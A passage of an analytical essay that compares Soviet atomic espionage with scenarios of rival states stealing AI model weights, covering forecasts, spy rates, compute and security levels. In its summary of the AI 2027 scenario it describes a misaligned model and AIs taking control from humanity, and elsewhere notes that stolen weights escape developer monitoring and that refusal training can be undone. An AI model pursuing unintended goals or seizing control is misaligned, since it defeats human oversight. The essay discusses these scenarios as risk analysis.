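|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 at a peacetime pace |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965, for any large country starting from nothing |
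| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest |

Taken literally, the CIA's forecast of mid-1953 would mean that espionage saved the Soviet Union nearly four years. The British forecast would mean 16 months, and Bethe and Seitz's about two years. Some forecasters were vaguer. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb for a long time to come, and in 1954 he admitted at a security hearing that this had been a bad guess.

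The forecasts were wrong for many reasons besides espionage. The CIA's analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed very little uranium in the Soviet Union. In January 1947 they learned that the factory in Bitterfeld was making 30 tons of pure calcium a month, when American output was three to five tons a year. The Bitterfeld calcium was enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts concluded that this implied two plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviets could not have the ore to run them. Steury adds that they based their timetable on American experience, which made no allowance for the Smyth Report, the German specialists or the knowledge that a bomb was possible. All of these would have helped a Soviet project even without spies.

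People also meant different things by "having a bomb". Gordin points out that some forecasters may have had a first test in mind and others a stockpile or a working reactor. The forecast was often five years, and it didn't shrink as time passed. Those with the most secret information tended to give the longest forecasts. Groves was one of them, and he knew how little uranium he had left for anyone else.

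On 1 June 1947, CIA analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor. They calculated that if progress from then on matched the American pace, the Soviets could have a bomb by January 1950 at the earliest, which they treated as the worst case. The first Soviet reactor, F-1, had actually started in December 1946. With that date, the same method gives early August 1949, three weeks before the real test. The calculation includes as much time for the Soviets to invent implosion as the Americans had needed, so its accuracy gives some support to a low estimate of the time espionage saved. The match may be partly luck, though, because the Soviets had better information than the Americans but worse industry.

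### Britain, France and China

The next three countries to test atomic bombs were Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Britain is the most useful comparison, because its scientists, including Fuchs, had learned about implosion by working at Los Alamos and did not need to steal the information. The British government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one almost six years later, in October 1952, while the Soviet crash programme took four years. Knowing the American design was evidently not enough to produce a bomb quickly.

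The comparison with Britain does not show how fast the Soviet Union would have been without the stolen design, because Britain never put comparable resources into the work. France and China are worse guides, because French governments hesitated over the bomb for much of the 1950s and China received Soviet technical help and then lost it. All three countries also started with public knowledge that did not exist in 1942.

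Gordin notes that no country has yet built its first bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project, which he puts at three and a half years. Later builders knew a bomb was possible and could read the Smyth Report, and some had much more help. This suggests building the plants takes years however good a country's information is. But no later builder, except perhaps Stalin, was in as much of a hurry as the United States was during the war.

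On this evidence, the most reasonable estimate is that all the espionage together saved one to two years. It is possible that it saved no time, but only if Soviet designers in a ruined country could have matched Los Alamos without it. A saving of three years is also possible, if without it they would have struggled with implosion and then had to wait for enriched uranium. The Joint Committee's figure of 18 months may be about right as a central guess, but the committee was too confident in saying "at least 18 months."

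### The Korean War

To Braithwaite, a gain of six months to two years seems insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. The Korean War is the best argument against this view. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene, but in early 1950 he agreed. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue in *Spies* that he did so partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans.

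North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If espionage saved more than ten months, then without it the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb by that date, and the war would have started without one, started later, or not started at all. A delay of about five months would have been enough to put the test after the date Stalin approved the invasion. The argument therefore holds for most of the low estimates too, but not if the theft saved no time. Even then, Stalin might have been more careful without espionage, because he would have been less certain when the bomb would be ready.

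It is much less certain that the bomb changed Stalin's mind. The Chinese Communists had won their civil war in the autumn of 1949, and American troops had left South Korea that summer. In January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive line in the Pacific that did not include Korea. Any of these events could have persuaded Stalin that the risk had fallen.

Stalin had also taken risks without a bomb, blockading Berlin in 1948 when only the United States had atomic weapons. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin wanted to show he could not be intimidated, and that he did not expect a war for another twenty or thirty years. Espionage may have helped him here in a way unrelated to the date of the Soviet test. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin knew from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and 56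 in 1948.

One successful test did not give Stalin much of a deterrent. The Soviet Union had very little plutonium in 1950, and Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view that the test did not make Stalin feel secure. The test frightened the Americans before the Soviet Union had any significant atomic force. When North Korea attacked South Korea, the United States intervened within days.

The test's effect on the hydrogen bomb is easier to trace. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was busy with the coming atomic test and did not act. At the end of January 1950, five months after that test, Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Beria then asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Truman was responding in large part to the Soviet atomic bomb, so a Soviet test in 1951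 instead of 1949 would probably have delayed both his decision and Stalin's.

Hall thought the early Soviet bomb had made the world safer. After his exposure in 1995, he suggested that without it the United States might have dropped atomic bombs on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, although he called such talk "purely hypothetical". His example applies to the Korean War, in which Chinese troops were fighting the Americans by the end of 1950. If the Soviet bomb had come in January 1951 or later, Stalin might have been less willing to let the war begin. But if the war had begun anyway, Truman could have used atomic bombs against China without having to fear Soviet nuclear retaliation.

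## Scenarios in which a rival state steals model weights

Unlike accounts of atomic espionage, most writing about a rival state stealing model weights describes hypothetical thefts. The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (April 2025), a month-by-month account by Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

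The writers extrapolated from trends and ran tabletop exercises in which people played governments and companies. They considered their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they described. The theft takes place in February 2027, in the more speculative part.

### A six-month lag and a single chance

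In the *AI 2027* scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, made up of smuggled, older and home-made chips. The evidence for the lag is thin, because it rests on one pair of released models and a guess about an unreleased one. A note in *AI 2027* cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that rivalled OpenAI's o1, released the month before. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that the real gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for some months before it released o1.

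The Chinese government then pools the country's resources. Almost half of China's AI computing power, or about 6 per cent of the world's total, goes to a collective led by DeepCent. Over 80 per cent of new chips go to one site beside a nuclear power plant.

Chinese spies have been taking OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets all along. The weights are harder to get, and China's intelligence agencies think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They must choose which model to steal. Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. A later model would be worth more, but by then OpenBrain might be too well protected. They wait for Agent-2, which triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and steal it in February 2027. OpenBrain discovers the theft almost at once.

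### What the stolen model does for DeepCent

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent needs about a month to run the stolen Agent-2 nearly as efficiently as an American company would. According to a note in the scenario, Agent-2 itself helps by fixing the software for China's mixture of chips.

OpenBrain had Agent-2 in January, so with a six-month lag DeepCent would have matched it in July. The theft gives DeepCent a working copy in March, about four months sooner. The scenario has no version without the theft, so this estimate assumes that DeepCent would otherwise have stayed six months behind.

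In the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August. Stealing Agent-2 has saved DeepCent from training the model and doing much of the research behind it, but has not given it any chips. DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10 per cent of the world's computing power to OpenBrain's 20 per cent. It also has to train Agent-2's successors itself. Russian spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use because Russia has no major AI project.

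*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, assigns each company's AI a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The figures below are for the version of the scenario in which neither side slows down.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's |
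|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

After the theft, DeepCent almost keeps pace for a few months and then falls far behind. Without Agent-2 it would presumably have fallen behind sooner, because OpenBrain's multiplier more than doubles between December and April.

Although DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months to two, it has more research to catch up on, because AI speeds up OpenBrain's work more by then. In the second half of 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier is between 1.5 and 2, so a six-month lag equals 9 to 12 months of research without AI. The multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so a two-month lag equals somewhere between 20 and 50 months of such research.

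### How the theft affects decisions about safety

The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. The United States and China both move forces around Taiwan.

By May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect politics and some who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might leak to the public. One spy goes undetected until August, when the government catches him by wiretapping employees. By then the response to the theft has sidelined or removed some of the people most likely to object if something went wrong.

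In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The safety team wants to stop using it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, and its AIs eventually become powerful enough to take control from humanity. *AI 2027* concludes that an international race will lead developers to cut corners on safety. In the other ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which speeds up research 70-fold, with a more transparent model that speeds it up 20-fold. By December, OpenBrain and DeepCent are level. OpenBrain avoids falling behind only because the President has forced other American companies to sell it most of their computing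 power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent.

The theft matters to this argument because a longer lead would have made it easier to slow down. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, OpenBrain has a model that is safer and more capable than its first replacement. A six-month lead might have covered that delay, but OpenBrain's lead was only two months. Still, the officials in the scenario already fear that a six-month lead could be decisive in war, so they might have opposed a pause even if China had stolen nothing. The theft and the close vote are also both invented, so the scenario shows how a theft could put pressure on a safety decision but isn't evidence that one would.

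### The security forecast

RAND, an American research institute, rates a developer's security from level 1 to level 5 by how capable an attacker it can withstand. Dean uses separate ratings for weights and for algorithmic secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte (about half a page of text) of the most important 10 kilobytes of research information from the past month.

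Dean expects OpenBrain's security for its weights to be at level 3 in December 2026, enough to keep out criminal groups but not the intelligence service of a major state. He expects its security for secrets to be at level 2.

Size is the main reason for the difference. Dean compares 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of secrets and says that moving the secrets takes about a million times less capacity, but his figures give a ratio of two billion. The error doesn't affect his argument, because a researcher can remember half a page of text either way. A second inconsistency matters more, because a smaller file is easier to steal. His table puts the leading model at 8 terabytes in December 2026, but in the scenario Agent-2 takes up only about 3 terabytes two months later.

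Dean based several of the forecasts partly on polls of security specialists. At a November 2024 workshop in Berkeley, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most, so the poll is weak evidence.

Ten people polled in January 2025 gave a 47 per cent chance that the American government would find out about a theft in 2027 within a month. Dean adjusted this upwards and assumed that it would find out. The whole American response depends on that assumption, because if the theft went unnoticed, the United States would not retaliate or tighten its security, and China could try again. The Soviet precedent suggests that a theft could go unnoticed, since American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in the month of the Soviet test.

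### The Manhattan Project spy rate

Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the staff with access to OpenBrain's most important secrets are leaking them to China, as willing spies or under coercion. That means 5 people out of 1,000 at the end of 2024. The number rises to 20 out of 2,000 two years later, then falls to 3 out of 300 in April 2027 as the company restricts access.

He says the starting rate is roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, but he cites no source and does not say whom he counted.

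Only a generous count reaches five spies. Fuchs and Hall clearly belong on the list, and Nunn May and Broda arguably do, although they worked outside the United States. The fifth would have to be someone like Greenglass, who was not among the project's most important people, or Pontecorvo, whose spying is unproven. Counting only Fuchs and Hall gives a rate of 0.2 per cent.

The group of 1,000 is also arbitrary. Four spies would be 1 per cent of a group of 400, which is closer to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's estimate of how many people knew anything vital. Historians may also have missed some spies because the evidence has gaps. A fair estimate from the record is therefore between 0.2 and 1 per cent, with Dean's figure near the middle.

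This range may still not apply to an AI company. It counts everyone who spied at any time during the project, while Dean's rate is for people leaking at a particular moment. The best Soviet sources also volunteered out of conviction, whereas many of the spies in *AI 2027* act under pressure, for example because they have family in China. The atomic case provides little evidence about how often such pressure works.

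One of Dean's polls allows a rough check. Respondents gave about a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government tried to select against this. If each researcher independently has a chance p of being compromised, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.51

which gives p ≈ 0.36 per cent. That is close to Dean's figure. But it reflects the opinion of about ten people, some of whom may have had the atomic spies in mind too.

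For a large company the exact rate hardly matters, because one spy is enough to leak a kilobyte.

| Compromised staff | Chance of at least one among 1,000 | Chance of at least one among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 86% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 39% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Dean's conclusion that algorithmic secrets will leak from a company with 1,000 well-informed staff therefore holds even at the lowest spy rate drawn from the atomic record. His forecast that OpenBrain will be free of spies once it has cut that number to 100 is more sensitive to the rate. None of these figures is the probability that the weights will be stolen, since a spy inside the company may be unable to take a file of several terabytes.

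### Why China steals only once

*AI 2027* includes one Chinese theft of model weights and describes whether to add a second, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, as a toss-up. One reason it gives for stopping at one is that OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make a second theft much harder. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain limits how much data can leave its datacentres, so another theft like the first would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect a larger operation in advance.

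AI 2027 also argues that China would have less to gain from a second theft. DeepCent is only two or three months behind OpenBrain for the rest of 2027. If it began stealing a model on the day OpenBrain finished it, and the theft took more than three months, DeepCent could have built an equivalent before the copy arrived.

This argument depends on leading models being very large. One reader who had commented on the scenario before publication later thought it more likely that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. He had noticed a trend towards smaller models that gain more of their ability in the later stages of training, and a limit on outgoing data protects a small file less. He still considered a single theft plausible.

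Sceptics have also questioned whether China would behave as the scenario describes. In 2025 private companies were leading Chinese AI development, and officials seemed more interested in practical uses than in a race. A government that had not pooled its chips would have less use for Agent-2, even if the model were easy to steal.

### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which he expected AI to be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. In the short term, he worried more about the theft of algorithmic secrets than about weights. He thought American companies would leak the methods behind the next generation of AI to China within a year or two, before they had a model whose theft would be decisive. Later, the worst case would be the theft of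 weights just as AI became able to automate AI research, because China could then immediately begin the same rapid improvement.

In Aschenbrenner's account, stolen secrets replace years of research and partly make up for having fewer chips. The thief still needs datacentres and power stations, but he thought China might be able to build those faster than the United States. This is his main disagreement with *AI 2027*, in which a shortage of computing power holds DeepCent back even after the theft. If he was right about Chinese construction, a theft would do more lasting damage to the American lead than *AI 2027* suggests.

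One of Aschenbrenner's atomic precedents comes from early reactor research. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that sufficiently pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, and Szilard pushed to keep the result secret. A misleading measurement led German physicists to turn to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner took this as evidence that keeping one result secret can send a rival down the wrong path. The example supports guarding research findings, which can be as short as a single number, but it has little bearing on weights. Better graphite figures also probably would not have given Germany a bomb, since its project had far fewer industrial resources than the American one.

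*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), an online assessment, judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Its writer discloses that AI probably produced more than 30 per cent of the text, so the verdicts warrant some caution. The prediction judged clearly wrong was Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source models would fade. If anyone can download a model nearly as capable as the leader's, a thief gains less time by stealing the leader's weights.

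### Sabotage as an alternative to theft

A state that is behind can also try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI), proposed a theory of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can disrupt the project, and knowing this should discourage it from trying.

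Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put espionage first, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can interfere. After that come covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on datacentres. For these attacks, a spy needs much less information than a full set of weights, and the state can act on it without the chips to run a stolen model. But sabotage only delays the leader and gives the weaker state no new capability. They also wanted developers to guard model weights, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

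Critics have asked how a state would know when to act, since a breakthrough in algorithms may not be visible from outside. Dean also forecasts that by December 2027 American sabotage will slow DeepCent by 40 per cent, while Chinese sabotage will slow OpenBrain by only 5 per cent, because the leader also has the better hacking AI. If he is right, the weaker state could not deter its rival by threatening cyberattacks and would have to threaten physical attack, which is much more dangerous to carry out.

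These percentages are guesses. In a poll that Dean used, respondents thought that to gain one extra month within three months, the United States, even as the leader, would need an AI able to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's AI could. *AI 2027* expresses uncertainty about whether attack or defence would have the upper hand, and accepts that stronger attacks could slow both countries considerably.

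### How the forecasts have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, Lifland reported that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, AI would go from automating coding to far surpassing humans between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

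The grading covered only 2025, so it did not test the scenario's prediction of the theft. If all events ran at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 22 months between publication and the theft would become 34, and China would steal Agent-2 in early 2028. The slower pace might also prevent the theft, because OpenBrain would have more time to improve its security before it had a model worth stealing.

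One of the qualitative errors in *AI 2027* was to place other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Lifland found that the leading American companies were at most about two months apart. If several companies have nearly equal models, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security. Improving OpenBrain's defences after the first theft would then achieve much less, unless its competitors did the same.

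A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), starts from this closer race, with two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. Rivals that close would put pressure on OpenBrain not to pause even if China had stolen nothing, so the theft in *AI 2027* may matter less to the decision about Agent-4 than it first appears.

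Some forecasters now expect AI to carry out the theft as well. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) include an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights of a model whose developer has not published them. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China relies on spies it has spent years placing inside OpenBrain. If an AI could do the spies' work, states that had never built such a network could steal weights too, although they would still need the chips to run them.

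## What stolen weights give a rival, and what limits their use

A thief who copies a leading model's weights has a finished model that someone else paid to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels the figure speculative. The Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If H100s averaged 40 per cent of that speed in training, 20,000 of them would have needed a little over three months to train GPT-5.

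The thief also doesn't have to run the experiments that came before the final training run. Experiments account for most of what AI companies spend on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The stolen weights give the thief the benefit of those experiments but don't include a record of them.

### Running copies

The file of weights is useless without code that does the right calculation with it. The file shows the size of each table of numbers but not everything the model does between tables, so a thief who did not also take the code would have to reconstruct part of it.

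A thief could at least check whether he had set up a stolen model correctly, because leading American companies publish their models' scores on public tests. When CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips in April 2026, it checked its set-up by repeating a public science test, and it reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. But CAISI had DeepSeek's recommended settings, and a thief might have to guess them.

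The chips have to hold the whole model in memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 15 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. But many models use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. Once such a model is loaded, the same chips can run many copies at once, each working on a different task.

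Suppose a stolen 2-terabyte model uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Chips generating text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so suppose they reach only 10 per cent of their peak speed, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each chip then averages 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

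Several large Chinese internet companies have obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On these assumptions, 10,000 chips would run 100,000 copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used about half for inference. That half would run 8.5 million copies of the same model.

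An intelligence service could do a great deal with 100,000 copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allowed each AI model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In a day, 10,000 chips could produce enough tokens for more than 4,000 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, though, so success there does not guarantee success against a real one.

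A rival can also pay to use many leading models. An attempt of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, costs about $85 at advertised prices. A state with the money to steal the weights could pay for many such attempts.

A rival that steals a model's weights can use the model outside its developer's control. A developer that runs its own model can watch what customers do with it, block dangerous requests and close accounts. AISI points out that the developer can do none of this once anyone can download the weights, and that whoever has them can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Both points also apply to a stolen copy. Theft may also be the only way to get a model that its developer keeps for itself or offers only to selected customers.

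Running copies takes few staff by the standards of AI research. Engineers who already operate large open-weight models could probably do most of the work. They would have more trouble if the stolen code was written for chips they don't use. About four-fifths of Google's computing power comes from chips it designed itself, so a thief who took a Google model would probably have to rewrite the code that runs it.

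### Further training and training data

A thief who has the weights can change the model. Small changes take little computing power. Training the model in the example on 4 billion tokens, about as many as it takes to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model, would take 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 70 days on one H100. The model is large enough that the work would have to be spread over many chips, and 10,000 of them would finish it in well under a day. This much training might be enough to remove the model's refusals or teach it the layout of a particular kind of network.

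Large improvements need reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Besides the weights, the thief needs enough inference compute for a huge number of attempts, a large collection of tasks that a computer can score, and people who know how to keep such training stable.

A thief can also use a stolen model to generate training data for their own models, a method called distillation. Rivals already do this through ordinary accounts. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a company come very close to a leading model's general abilities with several times less compute, although the evidence is patchy. In one comparison, distilling R1 into smaller models reduced the compute needed by several times on a test of graduate-level science and by more than a hundred times on a mathematics test.

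Having the weights makes distillation easier. The developer cannot limit how many questions the thief asks, and the thief can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which customers usually can't see. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The 10,000 chips in the example could generate that many in less than six hours.

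A thief short of chips might distil a stolen model into a much smaller one that needs less computing power, but the smaller model would lose some ability. R1 scored 97 per cent on the mathematics test and 72 per cent on the science test. A distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 93 per cent in mathematics but only 49 per cent in science.

### Using the model for AI research

The most valuable use of a stolen model might be helping to design its successor. This use also needs the most compute, because both the copies of the model and the experiments they propose have to run on chips. Even a hundred thousand copies would achieve little if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. They would also need human researchers to choose the problems and judge the results.

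China has many such people, but fewer at the very top. According to TIME, an analysis of authors at a leading AI conference found that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States does, but many of them move to the United States for work. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that a secret government project would struggle to find staff because China has a limited number of star researchers, most of them know one another, and many have worked abroad, which makes the state wary of them.

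### What the weights do not reveal

Stolen weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. They do not show which texts the developer used and in what proportions, which tasks it set in reinforcement learning, or which methods it tried and abandoned. A thief can guess at some of this by studying how the model behaves, and can learn a few other things from the weights themselves. For example, researchers found patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. But knowing which chips a developer used would be of little help in training the next model.

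Algorithmic secrets may be worth more than weights to a rival that trains its own models, because a stolen model falls further behind newer models every month, while a better training method improves every model the rival trains from then on. Methods are also easier to steal. Dean thought in 2025 that paying an office cleaner $5,000 might be enough to obtain important ones.

Stealing the leader's methods would narrow its advantage over a rival but would not remove its lead in compute. Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute and methods that get three times as much out of each chip, which together give it a thirtyfold advantage. Stealing the methods cuts this to tenfold, and no further theft of methods can reduce it, because both sides now use the same ones. Some methods would help the rival less than this, because their benefits grow with the size of the training run and the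 rival has less compute.

One reason to doubt that secrets are worth so much is that rivals often work them out without stealing anything. A theft then gains them only the months before the secret would have spread anyway. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, within months of OpenAI's o1. Researchers who change jobs also carry ideas with them.

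The other reason is delay. A company that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which Epoch AI estimates takes about three months, while the leader keeps advancing. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief can run them. A state that wants to break into foreign networks this year would therefore do better to steal the weights, while one with an AI industry and several years of competition ahead might prefer a spy who keeps reporting the leader's methods.

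### American and Chinese computing power

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which puts the total at about 20 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025. At that rate, a rival that bought no chips for a year would lose two-thirds of its share.

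China's share is much less certain. China shares the remaining 29 per cent with Europe, the Gulf states and all other American companies, unless Epoch AI's data miss a great many chips. *AI 2027* assumed 12 per cent for mid-2026, which is consistent with these figures. According to ChinaTalk, nobody has a high-confidence estimate, because satellite images of data centres do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

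The gap between individual companies is clearer. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

American export controls are one cause of the gap. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, having previously refused them by default. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and eligible chips faced a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's newer and faster chips remained barred.

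This opening did not last the year. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these older chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The day before, the American government had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said that it "sets everyone back in China".

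The Chinese government has also kept chips out, restricting imports of the H200 to push companies towards domestic processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would provide about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 70 per cent of what OpenAI used for inference in 2025. Beijing could let them in if it stole a model it badly wanted to run.

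Domestic chips could eventually free China from American export controls. Epoch AI thinks China is behind in making them and that the gap in AI capabilities is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is much less sure about the years after that. Running a stolen model on Chinese chips would also take more software work, because an American company would have written its code for other hardware.

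### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations measured the frontier lag in 2026, with different results.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
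| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 and leading closed models, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The first figure, from Epoch AI, is the only one that compares the two countries over several years. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The second uses the same index to compare open-weight with closed models. The comparisons overlap only partly because, although most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, some strong Chinese models are closed.

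Epoch AI's figure of four months for how far open-weight models were behind the leaders corresponded to a gap of 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month figure is probably lower because the leading models had recently improved faster than average. The top score was about 150 from August to November 2025, then rose to 159 by late April 2026.

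The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public. Developers can train for tests they know about. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

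AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and a model nearly seven months older on the long ones. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. In 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. But the comparison did not show whether open-weight models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in hacking that April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer Chinese model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American ones. The October figure, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, also suggests that the lag in hacking had not shrunk further.

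All these figures start from the date a company released its model. A thief inside the company could take a model months earlier, during testing, and would then gain more time than the lag after public release.

The open-weight figures matter most for states without a leading AI company. Such a state would never have built an equivalent model, but it could have downloaded one. Theft therefore saves it only the time until someone publishes weights of similar quality, which is roughly four to eight months after release by these measurements.

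### What happens to the gap after a theft

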